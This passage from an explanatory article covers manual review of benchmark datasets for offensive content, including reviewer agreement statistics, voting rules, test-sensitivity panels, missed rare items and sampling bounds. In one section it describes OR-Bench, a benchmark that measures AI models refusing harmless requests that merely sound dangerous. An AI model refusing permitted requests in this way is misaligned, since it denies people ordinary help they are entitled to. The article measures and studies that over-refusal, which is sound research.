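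Benchmark makers should log each removal with the item's identifier, the criterion it failed and the votes. Jang and colleagues publish counts of acceptances and rejections by criterion along with their code. Zhu and colleagues report keeping 669 of 750 candidates, or 89.2%. The 81 they dropped include requests that an AI reviewer rejected before any person saw them, so readers can't tell from the total how strict the five human reviewers were.

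### Removing harmful items and confirming them

Reviewers may read items either to remove harmful ones or to confirm that supposedly harmful ones really are harmful. The procedures look alike, but the same mistake has opposite effects. A reviewer who fails to recognise a slur leaves an offensive item in a mathematics benchmark but removes a useful one from a hate-speech benchmark.

The best-known review aimed at removing offensive items covered ImageNet, a database of some 14 million labelled photographs that shaped a decade of research on image recognition. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, so some photographs of people were labelled with insults. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the clean-up. Twelve graduate students from four countries reviewed the 2,832 categories under "person". They judged 1,593 of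 them (56%) unsafe, either because the label was offensive in itself, such as a racial slur, or because it could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a label for religion or sexual orientation.

The students judged category names rather than photographs. This made the task manageable, because one decision could cover hundreds of images, but a category with a harmless name can still contain a degrading picture. The researchers described the remaining 1,239 categories as only provisionally safe. They then asked online workers how easy each one was to picture, because a photograph cannot show that somebody is, say, a philanthropist. Only 158 categories were both safe and easy enough to picture. Most of the original "person" categories were offensive, and most of the rest were of little use for labelling photographs.

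*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so a truly harmful request in it would penalise models for correctly refusing it. To find such requests, two experts read all 1,319 prompts in a draft of the benchmark's hardest part, and at least one expert flagged 38 (2.9%). On a second look, the researchers judged most of the 38 to be difficult but safe, such as a request about making a self-defence tool at home that causes no permanent harm. They considered about nine debatable. One of these asked for ways to "legally bypass customs procedures", which could mean joining a trusted-traveller scheme or evading inspection.

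They kept all 38, reasoning that the debatable ones were few and might prompt useful discussion. This is defensible in a benchmark about borderline requests, but it means the review changed nothing. Readers told that experts checked 1,319 prompts might assume their objections had some effect.

FVH-Bench and CuRSE-Bench used reviews to confirm intended harm. Zhu and colleagues kept a request if at least four of the five reviewers answered yes to all four questions. Only one question asked about harm, so a reviewer who thought a request was harmful but filed under the wrong heading had to reject it. The acceptance rate is therefore a better measure of how many requests were well made than of how many were harmful. The same project also checked for unwanted harm. To test whether safety filters raise false alarms, the researchers made 200 harmless pictures in similar formats and checked that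 none contained harmful instructions or deceptive claims.

Jang and colleagues had two student researchers for each region judge every candidate symbol, gesture or practice, and kept only those that both accepted. An AI model then wrote several prompts around each one. Students selected the prompts they considered harmful, and at least one native speaker from the region then had to confirm the harm in each selected prompt. All 10,709 culture-specific prompts in the benchmark passed this last check.

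The native speakers were 26 unpaid volunteers from outside the research team. Two people, one from Brazil and one from Argentina, covered South America, which has 1,893 prompts in the final set. The East Asian volunteers came from China and Korea, although the region also includes Japan. The European volunteers came from Germany and Poland, yet one European prompt shows a tourist raising two fingers with the back of the hand outward, an insult mainly in Britain and Ireland. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody who checked a region knew every culture in it. A native speaker's confirmation is therefore stronger evidence for some prompts than for others.

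### What an agreement figure means

Benchmark makers often report how much their reviewers agreed as evidence that the criteria were clear. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers gave the same answer. It is misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose Ann and Ben read the same 1,000 items and each flag 20, ten of them the same. Their raw agreement is 98%, even though each flagged only half of the items the other did.

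| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ann passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 items, so their raw agreement is 98%. But nearly all of that comes from the 970 items that neither flagged. Ben agreed with Ann on only half of the items she considered harmful.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. The formula is

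kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often Ann and Ben would agree if each flagged 2% of the items at random. They would both flag an item with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The sum is 0.9608, so they would agree about 96% of the time without reading the items. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

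Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. When the items being flagged are rare, a few of them can also change kappa a lot. If Ann and Ben had shared 13 flags instead of ten, kappa would have been 0.64, so three items out of 1,000 would have moved their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial".

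Kappa also depends on how common harmful items are. Suppose Ann and Ben had worked on a hate-speech collection, each flagged 500 of the 1,000 items, and again disagreed on 20. Raw agreement would still be 98%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.96. Reviewers confirming harmful items in a hate-speech collection can therefore get a much higher kappa than reviewers searching ordinary exam questions for rare slurs, without being any more careful.

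Cui and colleagues report that their two experts agreed on more than 97% of the prompts. The experts would have reached that figure even if they had never flagged the same prompt, because one or both flagged only 38 of the 1,319 prompts and both passed the other 1,281 (97.1%). If each had flagged 19 prompts with no overlap, kappa would have been slightly below zero. Both experts may have flagged some of the same prompts, but Cui and colleagues don't report how many.

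Jang and colleagues calculated the kappa of 0.73 for CuRSE-Bench from the two students' judgements of the underlying symbols and practices, before adjudication, so it doesn't measure agreement about the 10,709 finished prompts. The students had also read the explanation of each symbol's meaning, which probably raised their agreement. The result is still respectable for such subtle material, and it covers every candidate rather than a convenient sample.

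Agreement among less specialised readers can be much lower. Cui and colleagues hired three workers through Scale AI to judge whether 100 prompts were safe. The workers first studied examples labelled by experts, and the researchers resolved their comments before they began. The three workers' agreement was 43%. If this means that all three gave the same answer on 43 prompts, it is not far above chance, because each worker called roughly 60 prompts safe, and three people answering at random in those proportions would all agree on about 29. The prompts were deliberately borderline, so reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary exam questions, but training alone did not give these workers a shared standard.

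### Why careful readers reach different verdicts

Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when a reviewer misses a word because they are tired, or doesn't know enough about the subject. Cui and colleagues give the example of a request to list controversial methods for gaining wealth quickly. The hired workers considered it a request for illegal advice, although day trading and investing in cryptocurrency would be lawful answers. Better training, or a reviewer who knew some finance, could have prevented this mistake.

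Other disagreements persist because people differ in what they find harmful. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and had them rate the same 15 social-media posts for toxicity. They also had 173 people rate a much larger set of posts. The posts included anti-Black remarks, vulgar language, and ordinary sentences in African American English. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to find the anti-Black remarks toxic and more likely to find the African American English sentences toxic.

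These raters objected to different posts than other raters did, rather than being less easily offended by everything, so a benchmark maker could not correct for the difference just by adjusting the threshold. Two review teams could remove the same number of items from a benchmark and leave behind quite different ones. The study cannot show that the beliefs caused the ratings. It also covers social-media posts rather than benchmark items, though a benchmark made from forum comments would contain the same kinds of language.

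Most reviews have too few reviewers to detect such patterns. If one of three reviewers objects to an item, the makers can't tell whether that person is unusual or represents millions of people. Lora Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset, released in 2023, to deal with this problem. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In another, raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Because each conversation has dozens of answers, researchers can compare answers between groups and see how much people within each group disagree.

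Later studies suggest that a single demographic category is often too crude to explain reviewers' disagreements. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Christopher Homan and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 101,000 safety ratings of chatbot conversations and found that race and gender mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. A benchmark maker who balances gender and race separately could still recruit nobody from a group whose judgements differ from the rest. In 2025 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues published DIVE, which extends this approach to images generated from 1,000 prompts. They again found that demographic groups differed in how harmful they judged the images to be, and that these differences varied with the content.

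Cultural knowledge has a different effect from belief, because a reviewer who doesn't know a code sees nothing to object to. Someone from Norway who passes the picture of the man in the green cap does so because they don't know what the cap means, not because they are tolerant. Jang and colleagues measured this effect with AI judges rather than people. The judges gave culture-specific prompts an average harm score of 7.74 out of 10 when they had background on the region and 6.92 without it, while the background made almost no difference to the scores of prompts that are offensive anywhere. Adding more reviewers, the usual safeguard, doesn't help when they all lack the same knowledge, since ten Norwegians would probably all pass the picture.

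Reviewers may also lack the context of the item itself. They usually see a sentence without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or what came before, and a term that sounds like an insult from a stranger can be an ordinary greeting between friends. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that people were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive if they were told that it was probably written in that dialect.

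Benchmark makers can often supply such context with little effort by showing the reviewer an item's source, the passage around it and the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The answer is especially useful. Without it, a reviewer might remove items that penalise prejudice from BBQ, a benchmark built around stereotypes, or might pass a harmless question whose "correct" answer rewards prejudice.

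### Majority vote, veto or a panel

When reviewers disagree, the makers need a rule for combining their votes. The choice has a large effect on what stays in the benchmark. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are harmful, and that three reviewers each flag 70% of the harmful items and, by mistake, 5% of the acceptable ones. If their errors are independent, the rules give roughly these results:

| Rule for removal | Harmful items removed (of 20) | Acceptable items removed (of 980) |
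|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer flags | 19 | 140 |
| At least two flag | 16 | 7 |
| All three flag | 7 | 0 |

Letting any reviewer veto an item catches nearly all the harmful items but discards a seventh of the good ones. A majority vote discards very few good items but misses four harmful ones. Requiring unanimity for removal is a poor rule because it catches fewer harmful items than the 14 a single reviewer would catch. Real reviewers also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same university department, so a veto would catch fewer harmful items in practice than the table shows.

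The effect is reversed when reviewers confirm items. Suppose that each of the five FVH-Bench reviewers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good request. Requiring a unanimous vote would lose 41% of the good requests. Accepting four votes out of five, as FVH-Bench did, would lose only 8% while still requiring broad agreement.

Under majority voting, a minority can lose every time. If one reviewer in five belongs to the group that an item insults, and only members of that group recognise the insult, the vote will be four to one for keeping it. The majority's answer then becomes the official label, and the dissenter's vote looks like an error. Cui and colleagues scored their three hired workers this way. The correct answer was the majority of five votes, one each from the three workers, an author of the paper and a panel of AI models. By that standard the workers were right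 71% to 78% of the time, the author 94% and the AI panel 93%. But the author and the AI panel helped set the standard they were judged by, and on borderline prompts a minority answer was not necessarily wrong.

A veto protects minorities better, but it gives the same power to a reviewer who objects to any mention of alcohol. The makers can avoid losing most of the acceptable items if a single flag leads to a second look instead of automatic removal. In the example above, about 160 items would go to adjudication, where somebody who knows the criteria could keep most of the 140 acceptable ones. This takes time, but far less than rereading all 1,000. The adjudicators must also be willing to uphold some of the objections; Cui and colleagues took a second look at every flagged prompt but kept them all.

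Another option is to give more weight to people from the groups that an item concerns. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Nitesh Goyal and colleagues had online comments rated by separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who belonged to neither group. The pools differed significantly in how they rated comments about those identities. If a benchmark has many such comments, its maker would therefore remove different items with a specialised panel than with a general one.

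One difficulty with panels is that members of a group disagree with one another, so one Black reviewer cannot settle what Black readers find offensive. Someone has to decide which groups get a panel, and a benchmark drawn from the whole web could insult hundreds of groups. Panels also give the most hurtful material to the people it is most likely to hurt. For most benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is to use a mixed team, give every objection a second look, and bring in outside readers for items about a particular community. CuRSE-Bench needed native speakers throughout because nobody else could judge its prompts, but a benchmark of algebra problems would not need them.

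How strict the screening rule is should depend on what the items are for. If a benchmark isn't meant to contain harmful content, a strict rule makes sense because doubtful items are easy to replace. In a benchmark about hate speech, the disputed items may be the most informative ones. If its makers keep only items that everyone recognises as hateful, they test models only on easy cases. They can instead keep the disputed items and publish the individual votes, so that users can see where reviewers disagreed. Jang and colleagues removed contested material, which makes their labels more reliable but limits what the benchmark can show about disagreements within a culture.

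### What educational testing learned from sensitivity panels

Publishers of school and university exams faced these problems decades before AI researchers did. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit that produces the GRE and TOEFL, has required a sensitivity review of its test questions since 1980. Trained reviewers read each question for material that could offend test takers or unfairly disadvantage some of them. ETS set out the principles in its *Guidelines for Fairness Review of Assessments* (2009 edition).

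The guidelines focus on barriers unrelated to the skill being tested. Some barriers involve knowledge. If a fractions problem relies on the scoring rules of American football, a recent immigrant may get it wrong despite understanding fractions. Others are emotional, as when a reading passage about a fatal house fire upsets a child who has lived through one. Others are physical, such as a needlessly detailed diagram that a student with poor eyesight cannot read. ETS advises writers of general tests to avoid certain topics altogether, including abortion, torture and rape. It makes an exception for material that a test needs to measure its subject, so a nursing exam may describe injuries and a history exam may cover slavery.

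Exam publishers can also check their reviewers' judgments against students' answers, which benchmark makers cannot do. Statisticians compare students from different groups who have the same overall score. If boys and girls of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). A large difference gives the publisher a reason to re-examine the question, but it doesn't prove that the question is unfair, since the groups may differ in a skill that the test is meant to measure.

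Studies comparing reviewers' judgements with item statistics found that reviewers were poor at predicting the statistics. In 1980 Jonathan Sandoval and Mary Miille asked Black, Mexican American and white judges to pick out the questions in a children's intelligence test that were harder for minority children. The judges could not identify them accurately, and those from minority groups did no better than the others. Barbara Plake, also in 1980, found little correspondence between judgements and statistics. In 1990 George Engelhard and colleagues compared bias reviewers' judgements with DIF results on certification tests for teachers and found agreement little better than chance.

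Offence is different from difficulty, so these results don't show that sensitivity panels are useless. A child can be insulted by the worksheet problem about slaves and still get the sum right. The problem would not stand out in the statistics, but any competent panel would reject it. Conversely, a question may be harder for one group because of an innocuous word that its members rarely use, and no reader would think to object. The studies do undermine the claim that reviewers can tell by reading which questions will distort scores. They also suggest that panellists from an affected group, who are good authorities on what insults them, may have no special insight into which questions other members of the group will get wrong.

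The second point has little practical relevance for benchmark makers, because their test takers are AI models, which do not belong to demographic groups. Benchmark makers therefore have no equivalent of DIF to show what their reviewers overlooked. The panel's judgement is usually the only evidence, so it matters more that the panel includes people who can recognise the problem.

Critics argue that sensitivity panels remove harmless and even admirable material. The education historian Diane Ravitch collected examples in *The Language Police* (2003). Reviewers for a proposed national reading test rejected a true story about a blind man who climbed a mountain because they thought it favoured children who lived near mountains and implied that blindness was a disadvantage. They also objected to a passage about owls, because owls are taboo for some Navajo people. In 2012 New York City's education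 department asked test publishers to avoid about 50 topics, including dinosaurs, which might offend people who reject evolution, and birthdays, which Jehovah's Witnesses do not celebrate. The department dropped the list after widespread ridicule.

The panels' incentives help explain such decisions. A reviewer who approves a passage that later causes a scandal will get the blame, while nobody complains about a passage that never appeared. Publishers also have plenty of other passages to choose from, so each removal seems harmless. Together, though, the removals can leave a reading test with nothing that a child would want to read. Defenders of the panels reply that a timed exam is a bad place to meet a distressing subject, because a child who is upset may lose marks that matter.

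That defence works for children, whose test results can affect their schooling, but it doesn't carry over to AI models. Benchmark makers who borrowed a school publisher's list of forbidden topics would lose questions about disease, war and evolution, and would learn less about how models handle medicine, history and biology. They would do better to borrow the ETS exception, under which a question about the slave trade belongs in a history benchmark because nobody can test the subject without it.

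## What manual review misses as collections grow

A panel can judge only the items it reads. Reading 10,000 items at 30 seconds each would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Viewing 80 million images at one second each would take about 11 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Thirty seconds is enough for a one-line arithmetic problem but not for an item that reviewers must check against detailed criteria. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that trained content reviewers produce several hundred labels a week. At 400 a week, one reviewer would need 25 weeks to label 10,000 items. Moderators work from more complicated rules than most benchmark makers do, so a careful review of 10,000 items by one person probably takes between two weeks and six months.

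### Why the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe a collection of 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, each shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Each picture's label was one of 75,062 nouns from WordNet, the dictionary whose insults also ended up in ImageNet. Software entered the nouns into image search engines and saved the results.

The 80 Million Tiny Images collection had been in use for over a decade when Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, pointed out that some of its categories were named after slurs. According to them, nobody had audited the collection before. They also counted the pictures under some of the offensive names. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 pictures labeled with one racial slur, and mentions other labels such as "child molester".

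VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) both say that Tiny Images also contained photographs taken up women's skirts. The main text of the audit reports such photographs from ImageNet instead. Prabhu and Birhane used software to narrow ImageNet's best-known subset, which has about 1.2 million training images, to a few clothing categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They then checked pictures by hand and confirmed 62 that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken without consent. Crowd workers had checked ImageNet's pictures years earlier, but only to confirm that each one matched its label. A photograph taken up somebody's skirt does show a miniskirt, so a worker with no other instructions would have approved it. Prabhu and Birhane argue that explicit instructions could have kept these pictures out.

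Antonio Torralba first said that the lab had taken Tiny Images offline to remove the offensive content, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*. The makers then withdrew it permanently. They explained in a statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), that the collection was too large and the pictures so small that people often could not make out what they showed. They said manual inspection, "even if feasible", would not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

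The size of 80 Million Tiny Images is a poor excuse for its offensive category names. At five seconds each, one person could have read all 75,062 nouns in about 104 hours and found the slurs before release. But deleting those categories would have left any degrading pictures filed under ordinary words, and the dataset's creators argue convincingly that the images are too small for manual review to catch these reliably. They had originally justified the small format by people's remarkable ability to recognise blurred scenes. However, recognising a beach in 1,024 pixels is much easier than noticing that a sunbather doesn't know about the camera, and additional reviewers would face the same lack of detail.

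### Two reviewers and the errors they share

Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 10,000 items are harmful and that each reviewer catches 80 of them, a recall of 80%. One reviewer misses 20. If a second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second will catch 16 of those 20 and leave four.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 items use a code that neither reviewer knows. Each reviewer still catches 80, but all 80 come from the other 90, so each misses one in nine of those. Both miss one in 81, or about one item. With the ten that neither recognises, about 11 harmful items remain.

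| Number of reviewers | Harmful items left if errors are independent | Harmful items left if nobody recognises ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |

The reviewers' results don't reveal a common blind spot. The reviewers share 64 finds if their errors are independent and about 71 if they tend to miss the same items. The team with the blind spot leaves more harmful items in the benchmark, but its reviewers agree more often and would report a higher kappa.

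Some makers might try to estimate what the reviewers missed with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For two reviewers, A and B, the formula is

estimated harmful items = (finds of A × finds of B) / shared finds

The share of A's items that B also finds estimates the share of all harmful items that B finds. If their errors are independent, B finds 64 of A's 80 items, or 80%. B's own 80 finds should then be 80% of the total, which gives the correct total of 100.

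With the common blind spot, B finds 71 of A's 80 items, or 89%. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 71.1 = 90. Together the reviewers have found 89 different items, so they would conclude that only one harmful item is left, when there are 11. The estimate leaves out the ten items that neither reviewer can recognise, because those items don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula.

The estimate is also too low if some items are harder to spot than others, since both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones. It can be too high if the reviewers specialise. Someone who knows racist codes and someone who knows sexual slang will share few finds, and a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many items remain. Most review teams are made up of people with similar backgrounds, so benchmark makers should treat the result as a minimum.

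The independence of people's errors depends on what causes them. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, asked volunteers to find a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice, in random order. With 18 letters on the screen, the volunteers missed 41% of the Ts the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the errors had been independent, they would have missed 15% both times. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the errors in this condition were random slips. If reviewers' errors followed the same pattern, two reviewers in the worked example would together miss about seven harmful items instead of four.

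That result is encouraging for double review, but it comes from one person looking twice for a T, which everyone can recognize. Hard-to-see targets produce more repeated errors. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. A second reviewer will probably catch a familiar swear word that the first skimmed past, but if neither knows a code, both will miss it every time. Benchmark makers therefore gain more from a second reviewer with a different background than from a third and fourth who resemble the first.

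### What a clean sample proves

Benchmark makers who can't read every item often read a random sample. If a share p of the items is harmful, the chance that a sample of n items contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% harmful items and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds nothing harmful in 300 random items can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the collection is harmful (the 95% upper bound).

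For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation, so statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

| Random items read, none harmful | 95% upper bound on prevalence | Harmful items there could still be in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
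| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

A check of 300 items would miss all 100 harmful items in the worked example's benchmark about one time in 20. To be 95% sure that the benchmark contained no harmful items, a reviewer would have to read 9,500 of its 10,000 items, because a single harmful item could be anywhere.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful item in the sample. If recall is 80%, a clean sample of 300 counts as only 240, and the upper bound rises to 1.25%, or 125 items. For codes that the reviewer doesn't know, a clean sample of any size provides no bound. The sample must be random too, because the first 300 rows of a file may all come from the same exam board, while the forum posts start at row 4,000.

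A sample with only a few harmful items gives a rough estimate of how common they are. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, a paper on a picture-inference dataset, reports six arguably offensive cases in 30,000. If the sample was random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 14,000 to one in 2,300. Online platforms have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of views at Pinterest goes to content that breaks its rules. Because violations are so rare and human labels so expensive, they use software to help choose the sample.

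A statement such as "we manually checked a sample" supports very little by itself. If the authors add that they drew 300 items at random and found nothing harmful, readers can conclude that the benchmark probably isn't full of obviously harmful items. A collection with 5% harmful items would almost never produce a clean sample of 300, so sampling is a quick way to decide whether a source is worth using. It can't show that the benchmark contains no offensive content, and authors who want to claim that have to read every item.

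### Why people miss rare items

The worked example gives each reviewer a recall of 80%, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their volunteers played the part of baggage screeners and searched cluttered artificial images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

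Experience doesn't protect people from missing rare items. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

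The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Benchmark reviewers look for similarly rare targets. Even if 1% of the items are harmful, a particular kind, such as a home address or an antisemitic code, may appear only once or twice in 10,000 items.

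Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Some offensive items are also easy to spot, such as an obscenity in a ten-word arithmetic problem. The effect is likely to matter more for subtle items, or for a single bad sentence in a long passage.

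Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with content moderators or people who screen benchmarks. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It analyses an earlier experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. Like screeners, the students judged one item at a time rather than searching for an object in a scene. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance.

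Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate even higher. If three reviewers make independent errors and each recognises a harmful item with probability p, the probability that at least two of them recognise it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p when p is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of the harmful items will catch only 35% by majority vote, but 78% if a single flag triggers a second look. A majority vote is therefore a bad rule for subtle, rare items, even among reviewers who share the same standards.

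One explanation for the effect is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and answer "no" more readily. Some misses are hasty keystrokes, which people can catch if the software lets them go back and correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls in up to 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did. The researchers still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, since two decades of earlier work would otherwise be hard to explain.

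Rarity can also make people stricter. In one task in David Levari and colleagues' *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), participants decided whether proposed research was ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. A reviewer near the end of 10,000 mostly harmless items might therefore miss a real slur and also flag a harmless joke about lawyers.

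The tests that benchmark makers give reviewers before hiring them can overstate how many harmful items those reviewers will catch in the benchmark. These tests usually contain plenty of harmful examples, because a test with only one in 100 would take too long. If recall dropped as it did in the 2005 experiment, a reviewer who caught 93% of the harmful items on the test would catch 70% in the benchmark. The reviewer would then miss 30 of every 100 harmful items, instead of the seven expected from the test.

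### Tired reviewers and planted items

Anyone who reads for 83 hours will get tired. Wolfe and colleagues cite studies showing that tired searchers make more errors, and others in which performance declined over a long session even among people who weren't tired. Norman Mackworth studied this decline for the Royal Air Force and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His subjects watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but subjects who alternated between watching and resting every half-hour did not get worse.

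Breaks are easy to schedule, and Mackworth's finding that they help sustain attention plausibly applies to screening, although his subjects watched a pointer, which is duller than reading questions, and couldn't set their own pace. His experiment also doesn't show that breaks keep reviewers from missing harmful items because they are rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen one all morning still has little reason to expect one after a rest.

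Psychologists have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, most of them without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of the failures. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, nor did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. Filming them improved their overall performance but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Results are mixed on whether having two people search helps.

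Planting known targets works better. Airports already use a system that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues tested a version of the idea with students looking for letters. In a control block, 10% of the displays contained a target. In another block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, and told the students after each whether they had found it. The students found more of the ordinary targets in the block with the extra displays. In a later experiment with eye tracking, students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with planted displays and 68.0% without.

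In another experiment, the students looked for two different letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking suggests this happened because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled them. A benchmark maker who planted only racial slurs could therefore expect reviewers to get better at finding slurs but not phone numbers or bomb recipes.

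Improving detection may also increase false positives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also led people to raise more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. False alarms matter less in a benchmark than in a hospital, because rechecking a flagged item doesn't frighten a patient.

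The number of planted items is a bigger obstacle. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a benchmark with 100 harmful items among 10,000, the makers would have to plant 3,200 more. Each reviewer would spend another 27 hours reading only harmful material, which could be distressing, and the makers would have to remove all 3,200 items before release. Planting a few dozen items of varied kinds would be more realistic. This might not improve detection much, but the makers could use the planted items to estimate what share of each kind their reviewers catch and to notice when a reviewer's attention is slipping.

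*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each mammogram. If a benchmark's budget covers only one, a second reviewer is probably the better choice, since they may also notice kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

Epping and colleagues tested two other changes on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants sorted images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers increased that share to half, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

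The second change was to ask how likely a cell was to be cancerous, instead of yes or no. When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. With probability answers, the researchers used the images with known labels to adjust each person's answers, averaged them over nine people, and adjusted the averages in the same way. This cut the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Adjusting the averages was essential because they were far too low. Roughly three quarters of the images that the group had rated about 30–40% likely to be cancerous were in fact cancerous.

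Benchmark makers could easily copy the question format by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion from 0 to 100. A reviewer who is 35% sure that a phrase is an insult would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, and the doubt would go unrecorded. Adjusting the ratings is harder, since it takes many items whose status is settled, and people disagree more about insults than pathologists do about blood cells.

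### When a benchmark is small enough to read in full

Most benchmarks are far smaller than Tiny Images. GSM8K has about 8,500 short word problems, which one person could read in 71 hours at 30 seconds each. CIFAR-10, a benchmark drawn from Tiny Images, has 60,000 pictures, which would take less than 17 hours at a second each. That is little time to spend on tests that thousands of researchers will use. When a benchmark consists of a few thousand short texts in one language, its makers have no good reason to check only a sample. Two people can read all of it within a few weeks, and the main remaining risks are the slips and shared blind spots described above.

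Manual review is much weaker for benchmarks in many languages. A set of 1,000 questions in 50 languages has 50,000 items, and no single team can read them all. Checking only the English original isn't enough, because a harmless sentence can become obscene in translation. Random sampling across the whole collection doesn't help much either. A sample of 300 would contain about six items in each language, and even if all six were clean, up to 39% of the items in that language could still be harmful or offensive. The makers need at least one competent reader for every language, and preferably two.

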